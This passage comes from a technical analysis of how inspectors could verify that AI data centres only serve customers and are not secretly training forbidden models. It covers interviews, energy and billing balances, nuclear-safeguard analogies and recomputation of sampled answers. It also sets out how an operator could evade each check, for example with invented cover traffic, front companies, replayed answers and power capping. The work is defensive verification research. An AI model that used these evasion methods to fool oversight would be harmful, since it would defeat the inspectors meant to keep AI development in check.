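Both checks would heavily burden an operator that claimed to serve the public. The 120 pods' worth of invented answers amounts to about 4 trillion tokens a day. If the inspector accepted no more than 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,000 words) a day per person or device, the operator would need 400 million people or devices. But much genuine traffic comes from companies' servers and from agents, which can use millions of tokens a day. Proof of personhood doesn't apply to these sources, so an operator would disguise its invented requests as traffic from them.

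A state can get around both checks more simply by influencing the authority that issues the keys or credentials. It could have a manufacturer certify devices that don't exist, or have credentials issued to fictitious people. It could also use real citizens' credentials without their knowledge.

### Interviews with large customers

Where a few customers send most of the requests, as in the Alibaba data, an inspector can cover a lot of the traffic with a small number of interviews. The inspector could pick customers at random, with probability proportional to the tokens they use, then ask them what they use the service for and compare their logs with the site's.

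Suppose invented customers account for a share *p* of the tokens, and an interview exposes an invented customer with probability *q*. The chance that *k* interviews expose at least one is

1 − (1 − *p* × *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

At the reference site, *p* is 30%. If no invented customer could pass an interview, 10 interviews would expose the fraud 97% of the time. If half of them could pass, 10 interviews would expose it 80% of the time and 20 interviews 96%.

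Interviews reveal more about customers than the other checks do, including their names, their products and perhaps their plans. They may also lead to a reseller, in which case the inspector has to trace the reseller's customers too. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran a service reselling American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. A state-backed operator could use real ministries or state companies as its customers, with real offices and well-prepared staff, so *q* might be close to zero. The operator's main risk is that each additional front adds people who know about the deception and might report it.

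### What advertising auditors miss

Online advertisers have had this problem for years. They pay for people to see or click on their advertisements, but some of the traffic comes from bots. The Media Rating Council, an industry accreditation body, divides this "invalid traffic" into two classes. Routine filters catch general invalid traffic, for example by comparing visitors with lists of known bots and data-centre addresses. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find because the bots imitate people.

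Estimates of how common invalid advertising traffic is vary widely. According to PPC Land (2026), the auditing firm DoubleVerify found fraud rates of 0.6% in the campaigns it protected and 2.8% in unprotected ones during 2025. Advanced Television's *Data* (2026) reports that Lunio put invalid traffic at 8.51% of all paid advertising traffic. Pixalate (2026) reported 18% for British websites and 36% for British mobile apps. The firms examine different advertisements and use different definitions, and all three sell protection against invalid traffic.

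Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* tested bot detection on traffic known to come from bots. A tool from the auditing firm Integral Ad Science labelled 17% of visits by openly declared bots as human. It did the same for 77% of visits by undeclared bots, although none of these were built to commit advertising fraud. The sample doesn't show how the tool performs on all traffic, but programs designed to deceive it would probably be harder to catch.

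If 30% of a site's requests were invented and an auditor caught only 23% of those, the auditor would find a rate of 6.9%. That is lower than Lunio's average for ordinary advertising, so the site might look cleaner than normal.

The advertising filters would also need major changes before an inspector could use them. They exclude bots because bots are worthless to advertisers, but a program that sends requests to an AI model can be a real customer, and it will often run in a data centre. The inspector has to find out who controls the program, which is harder than telling a program from a person.

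### Requests with no outside user

Honest sites also answer requests from their own company. A laboratory's staff use its models to write code, its agents run overnight, and its researchers run automated evaluations that send a model thousands of questions. No check on users can distinguish this traffic from cover traffic, because in both cases the operator is sending requests to itself.

An agreement could allow some of this work to go unchecked. Negotiators could set the amount using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, the inspector verifies as much of it as possible, and the chip-hours left unverified must be too few for a forbidden training run.

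The allowance for unchecked internal work would have to be small. On the earlier assumptions, a run like Beam's takes 72 pods for 21.9 days, or 1,577 pod-days. The reference site has 146,000 pod-days a year, so one run uses 1.1% of them. An allowance of 5% of the site's annual capacity would leave room for four such runs a year. Setting the allowance at half of one run, as a safety margin, would give the operator about 790 pod-days a year, equal to roughly two pods running all year.

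That figure depends on the run the agreement is meant to prevent. A run 100 times as large would need slightly more than the site's whole annual capacity, so a 5% allowance at one site would be harmless. But 22 such sites could together provide enough unchecked capacity for it, if low-communication training worked at that scale. Negotiators should therefore set one total in chip-hours for all of an operator's sites instead of a percentage for each.

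Two pods would probably not be enough for a large laboratory. The rest of its internal work could run on declared pods, and the operator could keep the requests and answers for later checks. nacicankaya expects that operators could store company-internal serving traffic indefinitely, though the law on keeping such data will vary. The inspector could then examine the internal work directly, so the amount of it would matter less.

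Requests from customers the inspector cannot confirm have to count towards the same allowance. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, showing that such requests make up less than 0.54% of the site's work would take about 560 random checks with no failures. Each check would also have to be reliable, and the advertising results give little reason to expect that.

### When all the customers answer to one government

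In a dispute between states, each side might reject the authority that the other trusts. At a Chinese site, the customers may include ministries and state-owned companies, and the state owns the main carriers and issues identity documents. Chinese inspectors at an American site would have similar doubts about federal agencies, defence contractors and carriers under secrecy orders. Either government might also have honest reasons for refusing to let a rival's inspectors interview its military customers.

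Using several checks helps less if one government controls the accounts, carriers, device keys, credentials and customers, because the checks could all fail together. If five checks were independent and each had a 50% chance of exposing a fraud, all five would miss it only 3% of the time.

A site can contribute to training even when its customer is real and legally separate from the operator. For example, a ministry could order answers as training data for a state laboratory, and every check would correctly confirm that the ministry is an outside user.

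These checks are more useful when a company is deceiving its own government, because the government can demand records from carriers and question customers under oath. Between rival states, the best evidence comes from customers and carriers in countries that neither side controls. If such customers accounted for 60% of the reference site's tokens and the inspector confirmed all their requests, the work of 160 pods would still be unconfirmed. That is more than twice as many pods as the Beam run needs, so the inspector would have to check what those pods computed as well as who sent the requests.

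## Reconciling traffic with power, token counts and bills

A data centre's records of chip use, electricity, output and income all reflect the same activity. An operator that trains in secret uses chips and power without delivering tokens or earning money. It can falsify one set of records, or send cover traffic in place of the missing tokens, but it then has to make every other set of records match. An inspector can look for mismatches between the records without recognising training in any of them.

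### The energy balance

Over any period, the electricity used by a serving site should equal

*e* × *N* + idle energy + energy for other declared work,

where *N* is the number of tokens the site wrote and *e* the energy per token for its declared model and hardware.

An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so the reference site's 102,400 chips draw up to 72 megawatts. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI chips account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. At 60%, the whole site would draw about 120 megawatts. At full output it generates 154 million tokens a second, so it would use 0.78 joules per token.

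Suppose, as before, that 120 pods (30% of the chips) train in secret, so output falls to 108 million tokens a second. If the site still draws 120 megawatts, the apparent energy per token rises by 43% to 1.11 joules.

Power draw might change, because it depends on the work the chips are doing. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, recorded 559 watts on an H200 mostly reading prompts and 273 watts when the same model also wrote 128 tokens per answer. If a training pod drew 20% more than a serving pod, the gap would widen to 51%. The operator could avoid this by capping the training chips' power.

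Chip-hours give a looser balance than electricity. Baker and colleagues note that chips run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed. An operator can exploit this by serving more efficiently than it declares. If it declared DeepSeek's 14,800 output tokens a second per writing server but achieved LMSYS's 22,300, it could deliver the same tokens with 34% fewer writing servers, and there would be no gap in either its chip-hours or its energy.

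Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspector assume efficient operation and help honest operators achieve it. They also warn that an operator might make false entries under other declared work, for example by claiming to have run one job several times or by submitting code full of calculations that its chips never performed. The inspector would have to look for duplicate jobs and examine the code.

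### How much energy per token varies

A 43% gap is small compared with the variation between genuine services. Chung and colleagues measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100s and the newer B200s. Batch size, the number of requests a chip handles together, had one of the largest effects. With a larger batch, more tokens share the energy used to read the model's weights and the power the chip draws regardless of load.

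| What differs | Difference in energy per output token | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of chips training in secret | 1.4 times | Calculated above |
| Batches of 1 and 64 requests on one H100 | 43–47 times | *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) |
| Batch sizes in a production-style test | 3–5 times | Chung and colleagues |
| Answers of 128 and 8,192 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 times | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
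| Ordinary model and mixture of experts of similar total size | 3.6 times | Chung and colleagues |
| Chat and long reasoning, same model | 2.1 times | Chung and colleagues |
| H100 and B200 at the same speed limit | Median 35% less on the B200, but anywhere from 82% less to 53% more | Chung and colleagues |

Some of these effects overlap. Long reasoning uses more energy per token partly because each request fills more memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. For Qwen 3 32B, the largest batch was 512 requests in chat and 128 in reasoning. When both ran at 128 requests, reasoning used 1.5 times as much energy per token as chat, down from 2.1 times.

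An inspector who calibrated energy per token on short answers could mistake a shift towards long reasoning answers for secret training. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found a strong linear relationship between energy and output length, which suggests that each token uses a fixed amount of energy. Vellaisamy and colleagues also fitted a straight line, but only for answers of up to 512 tokens. In much longer answers, each new token used more energy, probably because the chip had to read a growing cache.

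Prompts are harder still, because published figures for their energy use vary widely. In one of Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, reading 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens and writing the first token of each answer took 1,028 joules. Writing another 511 tokens per answer took 10,427 joules, so each output token used about 41 times as much energy as a prompt token. LMSYS's servers could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300, which implies a ratio of only 2.3 if the servers that read prompts draw the same power as those that write answers. A simplified estimate in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), for a model with 70 billion parameters, is 262 millijoules per token for a short prompt and 218 per output token.

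If no prompts were cached, moving from DeepSeek's 3.6 prompt tokens per output token to the 14 on the hosting platform described earlier would raise energy per output token by 23% at a ratio of 41 and by about 175% at a ratio of 2.3. An inspector who counted only output tokens could see a gap far larger than 43% at an honest site.

The balance therefore needs separate counts. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) relates a chip's energy to three of them: output tokens, new prompt tokens and prompt tokens already in the cache. In place of *e* × *N*, the inspector would use

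*e*<sub>out</sub> × *N*<sub>out</sub> + *e*<sub>new</sub> × *N*<sub>new</sub> + *e*<sub>cached</sub> × *N*<sub>cached</sub>

and measure all three energy costs on the site's own machines.

### When a gap is large enough to see

Most of the variation in the table is predictable once the model, hardware and settings are known. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues' *TokenJoule* (2026) calculates energy from the arithmetic and memory traffic that a job requires. Its average error was 3.4% for inference on one A100 chip, 6.8% for inference on groups of two to eight, and 9.5% on 81 inference measurements published by another team.

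These are average errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times as large, or 8.5% for the groups of chips and 12% for the outside measurements. The next table shows how many pods would have to train secretly to raise the apparent energy per token by three standard deviations, a cautious threshold for an alarm. It assumes that power stays the same and the operator doesn't claim that any pods were idle.

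| Standard deviation of the expected energy | Rise needed for an alarm | Pods training, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12 |
| 5% | 15% | 52 |
| 10% | 30% | 92 |
| 20% | 60% | 150 |

With an uncertainty of 8.5 or 12%, the inspector would detect the 43% gap. But a run like Beam's needs only 72 pods and would raise the energy per token by 22%, which is below the detection threshold in both cases. To detect it, the inspector would need a standard deviation of about 7% or less. Calibration at the site might achieve that for a stable service with one model. If the operator keeps the model or batch size secret, or changes them without warning, the inspector can't distinguish even the 43% gap from honest variation.

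Karfakis and colleagues measured only the chips' own energy. A whole-building meter also records the energy used by cooling, storage and ordinary processors, so meters on the servers would be better. The inspector should also count completed work instead of incoming requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a one-megawatt serving site that failed to complete about 15% of requests at the highest demand.

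### Power and traffic through the day

An operator can explain a fall in output by saying that it lost customers and some pods are idle. Idle chips still draw power, so this explanation accounts for part of the gap between power use and output. Suppose the reference site draws 40 megawatts with no requests, plus an amount proportional to the tokens it generates, which reaches 80 megawatts at full output. The table compares an honest site with one where 120 pods train at full power.

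| Tokens per second | Honest site | 120 pods training | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 million | 96 MW | 120 MW | 25% |
| 54 million | 68 MW | 92 MW | 35% |
| None | 40 MW | 64 MW | 60% |

If the operator claims that some pods are idle, the gap at 108 million tokens a second shrinks from 43% to 25%. But the excess stays at 24 megawatts as demand falls, so it is easiest to see at night. If the inspector plots power against tokens every few minutes, steady training raises the whole line above that of honest serving without changing its slope. A single monthly total would not show this shift.

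*From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a more detailed method, designed for planning electricity supplies. It learns how much power a server draws while processing prompts, generating answers or idle, then estimates power draw over time for a given stream of requests. The median energy error was below 5% for most configurations tested. An inspector could feed the site's recorded requests into such a model and compare its estimates with the meter readings.

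The traffic and power records won't match second by second. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 7,000-token answer takes almost six minutes. A service that streams its answers sends tokens while the chips work, but one that waits for the complete answer sends all its traffic after the chips have used most of the energy. Comparing averages over 10 or 15 minutes would remove much of the mismatch this delay causes. This check is separate from trying to recognise training by its power pattern alone.

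An operator could avoid this by slowing the training whenever demand fell, so that the secret pods' power use followed the same pattern as that of serving pods. If demand averaged 60% of its peak, the training would take about 1.7 times as long. The operator would also have to send invented tokens to account for the energy.

By adding enough invented tokens, the operator can make the token count fully account for the energy used. Adding 46 million a second takes very little bandwidth and brings the apparent output back to 154 million a second and the energy per token back to 0.78 joules. The inspector then has to find out whether the chips computed those tokens, which requires recomputation, and whether anyone paid for them.

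### What the bills add

If the site charged $1 per million output tokens, its 46 million invented tokens a second would be worth about $4 million a day, or $87 million over a run as long as Beam's. The operator needs matching payments if it books these tokens as sales, and its average income per token falls if it doesn't book them.

That average also varies for legitimate reasons. Suppose the full price is $1 per million output tokens, and of every 100 output tokens, 40 go to customers at full price, 25 to large customers with a 40% discount, 20 to free users and 15 to the company's own staff. The site then earns an average of 55 cents per million output tokens. If 30% of all tokens are invented ones that nobody pays for, the average falls to 38.5 cents. A new free service or deeper discounts could have the same effect. Subscriptions add to the variation because subscribers pay a fixed fee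 however much they use.

Cached prompts can change the average income per output token more than secret training would. Suppose the site also charges 25 cents per million new prompt tokens and 2.5 cents per million cached ones. The typical agent request described earlier, with 70,026 prompt tokens (98.1% cached) and 188 output tokens, would cost about 0.22 cents, and output would account for 8% of that. Income per million output tokens would be almost $12, compared with $1.90 for a chat service whose users send 3.6 new prompt tokens for each output token they receive.

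The inspector should therefore reconcile full-price sales, discounted sales, free use and internal use separately, and count cached prompts on their own. In the example, invented tokens booked as free or internal would raise the unpaid share of output from 35% to 54.5%. The operator would then have to support that increase with evidence about real users or records of its own work. Internal use is the hardest category to verify, because a company can set any price for work it does for itself and no money has to pass through a bank.

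Payments are also easier to fake than electricity use because the operator can get the money back. The operator could give a front company $4 million a day and receive the same sum as payment for tokens, at the cost of some taxes and fees. The bank's records would be accurate, so the inspector would have to find out where the front company got its money.

Energy use isn't a reliable check on the bills either. As Vellaisamy and colleagues point out, providers charge by the token, but chips use energy for as long as they work on a request. Two customers with equal bills can therefore use quite different amounts of electricity.

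### Which records need an accomplice

The balance is independent of the operator only to the extent that other parties keep its records. An operator can rewrite its own logs in an afternoon, but it would have to involve someone else to change a utility's meter readings.

| Record | Keeper | What the operator can do alone | Who would have to help it go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts and serving logs | Operator | Rewrite them | Nobody |
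| Prices and invoices | Operator | Invent sales or book tokens as free | Customers, if the inspector contacts them |
| Traffic at the building's edge | Inspector | Add traffic | Someone who can tamper with the tap |
| Power of individual servers | Inspector, using sealed meters | Waste power or use a hidden supply | Installers or guards |
| Electricity supplied to the site | Utility | Run its own generators | The utility |
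| Payments | Bank | Send its own money through a front company | The bank, to change or delete entries |
| Published accounts | Operator and auditor | Choose prices for internal transfers | The auditor |

Logs and invoices should count as weak evidence until other evidence confirms them. nacicankaya presents tap records as a "ground truth" for later checks. These records can confirm how much text left the building, but not who wanted it. Electricity use is stronger evidence against hidden training, because an operator has to supply real power to the chips.

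Baker and colleagues warn about hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. In the example, the operator would need 24 megawatts from such a source, the output of a dozen two-megawatt generators, to remove the excess. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the meters with the site's electrical equipment, cooling and heat output, which would make a supply of that size hard to conceal. The meters could stay on site, where inspectors would read them under the operator's supervision.

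Where one government controls both the utility and the banks, sealed meters and taps matter far more than bills.

### How nuclear inspectors judge an uncertain balance

Nuclear inspectors have had to draw conclusions from imperfect balances for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference between what a plant's books show and what a physical count finds *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. Its formula is

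MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*,

where *PB* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *X* the additions, *Y* the removals and *PE* the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. Its books show 120 kilograms. If a count finds 117, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

A plant that handles sealed items should have a MUF of zero, but one that handles powders or liquids almost never will, because every measurement contains some error. The IAEA combines those errors into a standard deviation and typically treats a MUF as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations. If the standard deviation in the example were 5 kilograms, a MUF of 3 kilograms would not be significant, though someone could still have taken some plutonium.

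The expected standard deviation is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for separate scrap storage and 25% for separate waste storage. The energy predictions discussed above, at about 8.5 to 12%, are worse than the accounts for scrap but better than those for waste.

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft of nuclear material. In *diversion into MUF*, the operator records the true amounts and hopes the loss will pass for measurement error. Secret training that leaves a small gap in the energy balance works the same way. In *diversion into D*, the operator records material that is no longer there, and an inspector can find the fraud only by measuring independently. Inventing tokens is equivalent, because the records balance until someone checks the computation behind them.

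The agency also watches for "MUF tuners", entries such as waste or measured discards that an operator can adjust to bring the MUF to a convenient value. A data centre operator could adjust idle time, internal use and other declared work in the same way. An inspector should set limits on these entries in advance and investigate if they grow whenever the energy balance would otherwise show a gap.

A large difference can be misleading, as it was at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 government scientists said the plant should have yielded 206 kilograms more plutonium since 1977. In April the government reduced the figure to 59 kilograms and blamed a calculation error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material and worked with Japan on better measurements, according to UN News'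 *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The revised difference was under 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, but it was still enough for seven bombs at the usual planning figure of 8 kilograms each.

This problem is worse at larger plants. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by the Japanese campaign group CNIC, compared the 259 kilograms of plutonium that Tokai separated in 2004 with about 3.5 tonnes expected from tests at the new Rokkasho plant. An uncertainty of 1% is 2.6 kilograms for Tokai and 35 kilograms for Rokkasho. Similarly, a run that needs 72 pods takes up 18% of the reference site but 1.8% of a site ten times as large.

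Nuclear inspectors divide plants into smaller areas and draw up a material balance for each. A data centre inspector could do the same with a power meter and a network tap for every pod. The inspector could then see that a pod that only trains uses power without delivering any tokens, which is much easier to spot than a 22% rise across the site. The operator could respond by having every pod serve for part of the time, but this would complicate the training and still leave some unexplained power use at each pod, though less than before.

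As with repeated alarms, averaging balances over many months helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose secret training on 15 pods raises the energy per token by about 4%, and each monthly balance has an uncertainty of 5%. With independent errors, the average over 16 months has an uncertainty of only 1.25%, so the rise is more than three standard deviations. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* treats even measurement biases as random over long enough periods, whereas the IAEA's glossary says that repeating measurements cannot reduce a systematic error. The IAEA's more cautious view suits data centres better, because an inspector who has the wrong figure for a model's energy per token would repeat that mistake every month.

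A nuclear inspector can also reweigh plutonium later. Computation leaves nothing comparable to measure once it has finished, so an inspector who didn't record power and traffic at the time can't measure them later.

Inspectors should therefore investigate an unexplained gap before accusing the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then concentrating checks on the suspicious part of the site and, if necessary, using more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

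The IAEA's formula for choosing a sample shows how small the closer look could be. To have a probability of only *β* of missing all *D* defective items among *N*, an inspector checks

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

items at random. If 72 of the reference site's 400 pods were training, 17 pods would be enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would still need a check that reliably exposes a training pod, and the operator must not have time to stop the run before the inspector reaches it.

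## Recomputing a sample of the recorded traffic

An operator that invents enough answers can make its traffic, token counts and energy use consistent, but the text of those answers is harder to fake. A language model given the same prompt, settings and random numbers produces the same answer, or nearly the same. An inspector can therefore rerun a few recorded requests on a trusted machine to check whether the declared model wrote what the site sent.

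### One answer, from tap to verdict

The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* records all the traffic but checks very little of it. Suppose the model writes 120 tokens for one user and then 70 for another, and each token leaves in its own packet. The tap computes one hash for every 150 packets. The first hash covers the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40.

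The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector, and both sides record when each one arrives. A hash doesn't reveal the text, but if the operator later changes a word, the hash will no longer match. The operator keeps the prompts and answers, along with a list of which packets belong to which hash.

Weeks later, the inspector picks the first hash at random. The operator must enter both requests and their answers into a secure checking facility. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets, checks whether they give the recorded hash, and reruns the requests on the declared model. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the operator fails the check. If the hash matches but the rerun produces different text, the operator may have cheated. But Cankaya notes that a technical fault could have the same effect, so that result calls for an investigation.

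The number of packets per hash is a compromise. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and looking for a match. Putting 100 packets in each hash makes this guessing impractical. But if one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would require rerunning the whole month.

Storing the traffic is affordable. At full rate, the reference site sends about 1.2 million terabytes a year. At the paper's price of €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing a year's traffic would cost about €22 million, roughly half a percent of the cost of the site. Storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrapping later would cut that to about €350,000.

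### One check a day

Random checks of records follow the same formula as the interviews with customers. If every check of a false record exposes it, *k* checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the share of records that are false. Ten checks give a 97% chance when that share is 30%, but at 0.1% it takes 3,200 checks to reach 96%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records. If answers averaged 600 tokens, the reference site would produce about 22 billion answers a day, and ten checks would still have a 97% chance of finding a false record if 30% were false.

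The table shows what an operator could gain by inventing answers. It assumes the operator claims that all 400 pods are serving at full rate, so every 1% of invented answers frees four pods for training.

| Invented answers | Pods freed | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to repeat the Beam run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 9 | 13 days |
| 18% | 72 | 16 | 22 days |
| 1% | 4 | 299 | 13 months |
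| 0.1% | 0.4 | 2,995 | 11 years |

Training more slowly doesn't help the operator. A run on half as many pods needs half as many invented answers at any moment, but it lasts twice as long, so the inspector makes twice as many checks. In every row, one random check a day would have about a 98% or greater chance of exposing a run of this size. At a site ten times as large, the same run would make up a tenth as large a share of the site, and the inspector would need ten checks a day for about the same chance of exposing it.

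The reruns take little computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do that in under three hours. The same number of typical agent requests, at 70,000 tokens each, would take at least 12 times as long.

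### Convincing cover takes the chips meant for training

Filler text and the output of a smaller model both fail a rerun, so the operator has to run the declared model, which uses all 120 pods it wanted for training. A rerun shows which model produced the text but not where, so the operator could compute the answers at another site, but if it had 120 spare pods at an uninspected site, it could train there instead.

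The check has to cover how the model chose each token. Some proposed methods instead compare a compressed sample of the model's intermediate values, which the operator records while serving. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) points out that an operator could make up arbitrary text, have the model read it and record valid values. Reading is often three to five times faster than writing, so cover traffic that would take 120 pods to write would take only 24 to 40 to read. That would free at least 80 pods for training, which is more than the Beam run needs.

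### What a successful rerun leaves open

An operator could also resend old answers. If it resent last month's prompts and answers with the same random numbers, a rerun would reproduce the answers, even though the chips computed nothing the second time. The facility could search for repeated requests. The inspector could also issue new random numbers every hour and require the operator to use them. Old answers would then no longer match a rerun, but this works only for requests that involve random sampling.

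Pointless requests also pass recomputation if the declared model really answers them. Answering them frees no chips for training, but the answers may still serve as training data for another model.

Chip time that leaves no record is a bigger problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* argues that enough successful checks give the inspector confidence that the chips had no time for hidden jobs. That follows only if genuine answers account for nearly all of the site's capacity. If the records cover the output of 280 of the site's 400 pods, the other 120 may be idle or training, and rerunning the answers can't show which. An operator that serves more efficiently than it declares can also free chips without sending any false answers. The energy balance is one way to look for this unrecorded time.

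The inspector can also test whether supposedly idle pods are empty by filling their memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A pod that holds all the data has no room for a model in training. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes. The inspector has to make sure the pod isn't fetching the data from another machine, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's.

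### When honest reruns differ

Honest answers don't always pass by default, although the sampling arithmetic assumes they do. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and often the number of requests in the batch. A different order can give a slightly different result, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses. The rest of the answer may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, although it always chose the most likely token.

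Their own method tolerates such differences. A model gives every possible next token a score, and common serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If the operator records the seed, the starting number for the noise, the inspector can recreate the same noise. The checking machine reads the whole recorded answer at once and works out which token it would have picked at each position, so an early difference can't change everything after it. Where the choices differ, the method measures how far the recorded token's score fell below that of the checking machine's choice.

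In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the two smaller models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed, or a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, after 100 to 500 tokens. Invented text should be at least as easy to detect. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and for the largest model, differences between A100 and H200 chips could hide a slight change in the sampling settings. The median agent answer described earlier has only 188 tokens, so the inspector would sometimes have to judge several answers together.

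Karvonen and colleagues measured performance with up to 1% of honest samples wrongly flagged. At a 1% rate, 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms, compared with about three real detections if 0.1% of the records were false. The same error rate would do little to hide a large fraud, because if 30% of the records were false, about three checks in ten would fail, compared with one in a hundred at an honest site.

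### Making reruns exact

To find small frauds, the inspector needs reruns that match to the last bit. Cankaya found that ordinary serving software already produces them if the rerun uses the same type of chip, model weights, software versions, batch size and division of work among chips. Of these, only the batch size changes during serving, so the operator has to log just one extra number for each round of tokens. Reruns of some compressed models did not match exactly because their software adds numbers in whatever order they become ready.

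The checking machine doesn't need the same chips as the machines it checks. Cankaya's emulator runs on ordinary processors and reproduced every bit of the tested calculations for four types of Nvidia chip. Most of the tests covered individual parts of a model with 4 billion parameters. The emulator doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, and the work doesn't cover training.

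Engineers can also make each answer independent of the rest of the batch, but this used to slow serving badly. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one such request in a batch of 11 cut throughput by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two common serving programs. It cut throughput by 4 to 5% on a model with 8 billion parameters. *Vosti* (2026) provides a stronger guarantee, with machine-checked proofs that batching and caching don't change a model's results.

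A 5% loss at the reference site would equal 20 pods, worth about $240 million, so logging batch sizes looks cheaper if it works as well on large production models. The logged sizes also help the inspector estimate chip time, because larger batches serve more tokens per chip and an exact rerun can show whether the operator declared the batch size correctly. A rerun can't show this if the serving method makes outputs independent of the batch. Long prompts can also prevent the check, since in Cankaya's tests batch size stopped affecting how the model read sequences of more than about 4,000 tokens.

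Exact reruns are also preferable because any tolerance for differences leaves an operator some room to hide a signal in genuine answers.

### More assurance than a cap, but more to trust

Recomputation can establish which model produced the answers and expose cover traffic that looks like real serving from outside. Unlike a bandwidth cap, it requires access to the messages, so the operator has to store its users' conversations and bring the model into the checking facility. The inspector must not learn the contents of the conversations or the model. Cankaya says even a few leaked bits could matter, and proposes using at least three separate groups of machines inside the operator's building, with no connection to other networks. The operator, the inspector and a third party each trust a different group. The groups release a result only if they agree, and if nothing is wrong, the result contains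 little more than the hashes they checked.

The reruns can use ordinary fast chips that neither side trusts. A small, simple device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it. The faster method in *DiFR* weakens this protection because the chips have to read the recorded answer. The device would have to withhold something else, such as a recorded sample of the model's intermediate values.

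Arms inspectors have used the same principle with two systems, CIVET and TRIS, which analyse radiation measurements from nuclear warheads without showing inspectors the sensitive data. CIVET gives them only a yes-or-no answer. An AI facility would have to run far more complicated software, and nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind and tried to break it.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, might eventually replace the facility. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one proof covering 2,048 tokens takes about 803 seconds on an A100. At that rate, a single chip would need a little over two hours to produce ten proofs and a month to produce 3,200. These proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet combined them with an exact emulation of a chip's rounding.

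A cap also slows a forbidden training run from the first day, while a random check may not expose the run until it has finished. But inspectors can start recording hashes before the two sides have agreed on a checking facility, as long as the operator keeps the data.
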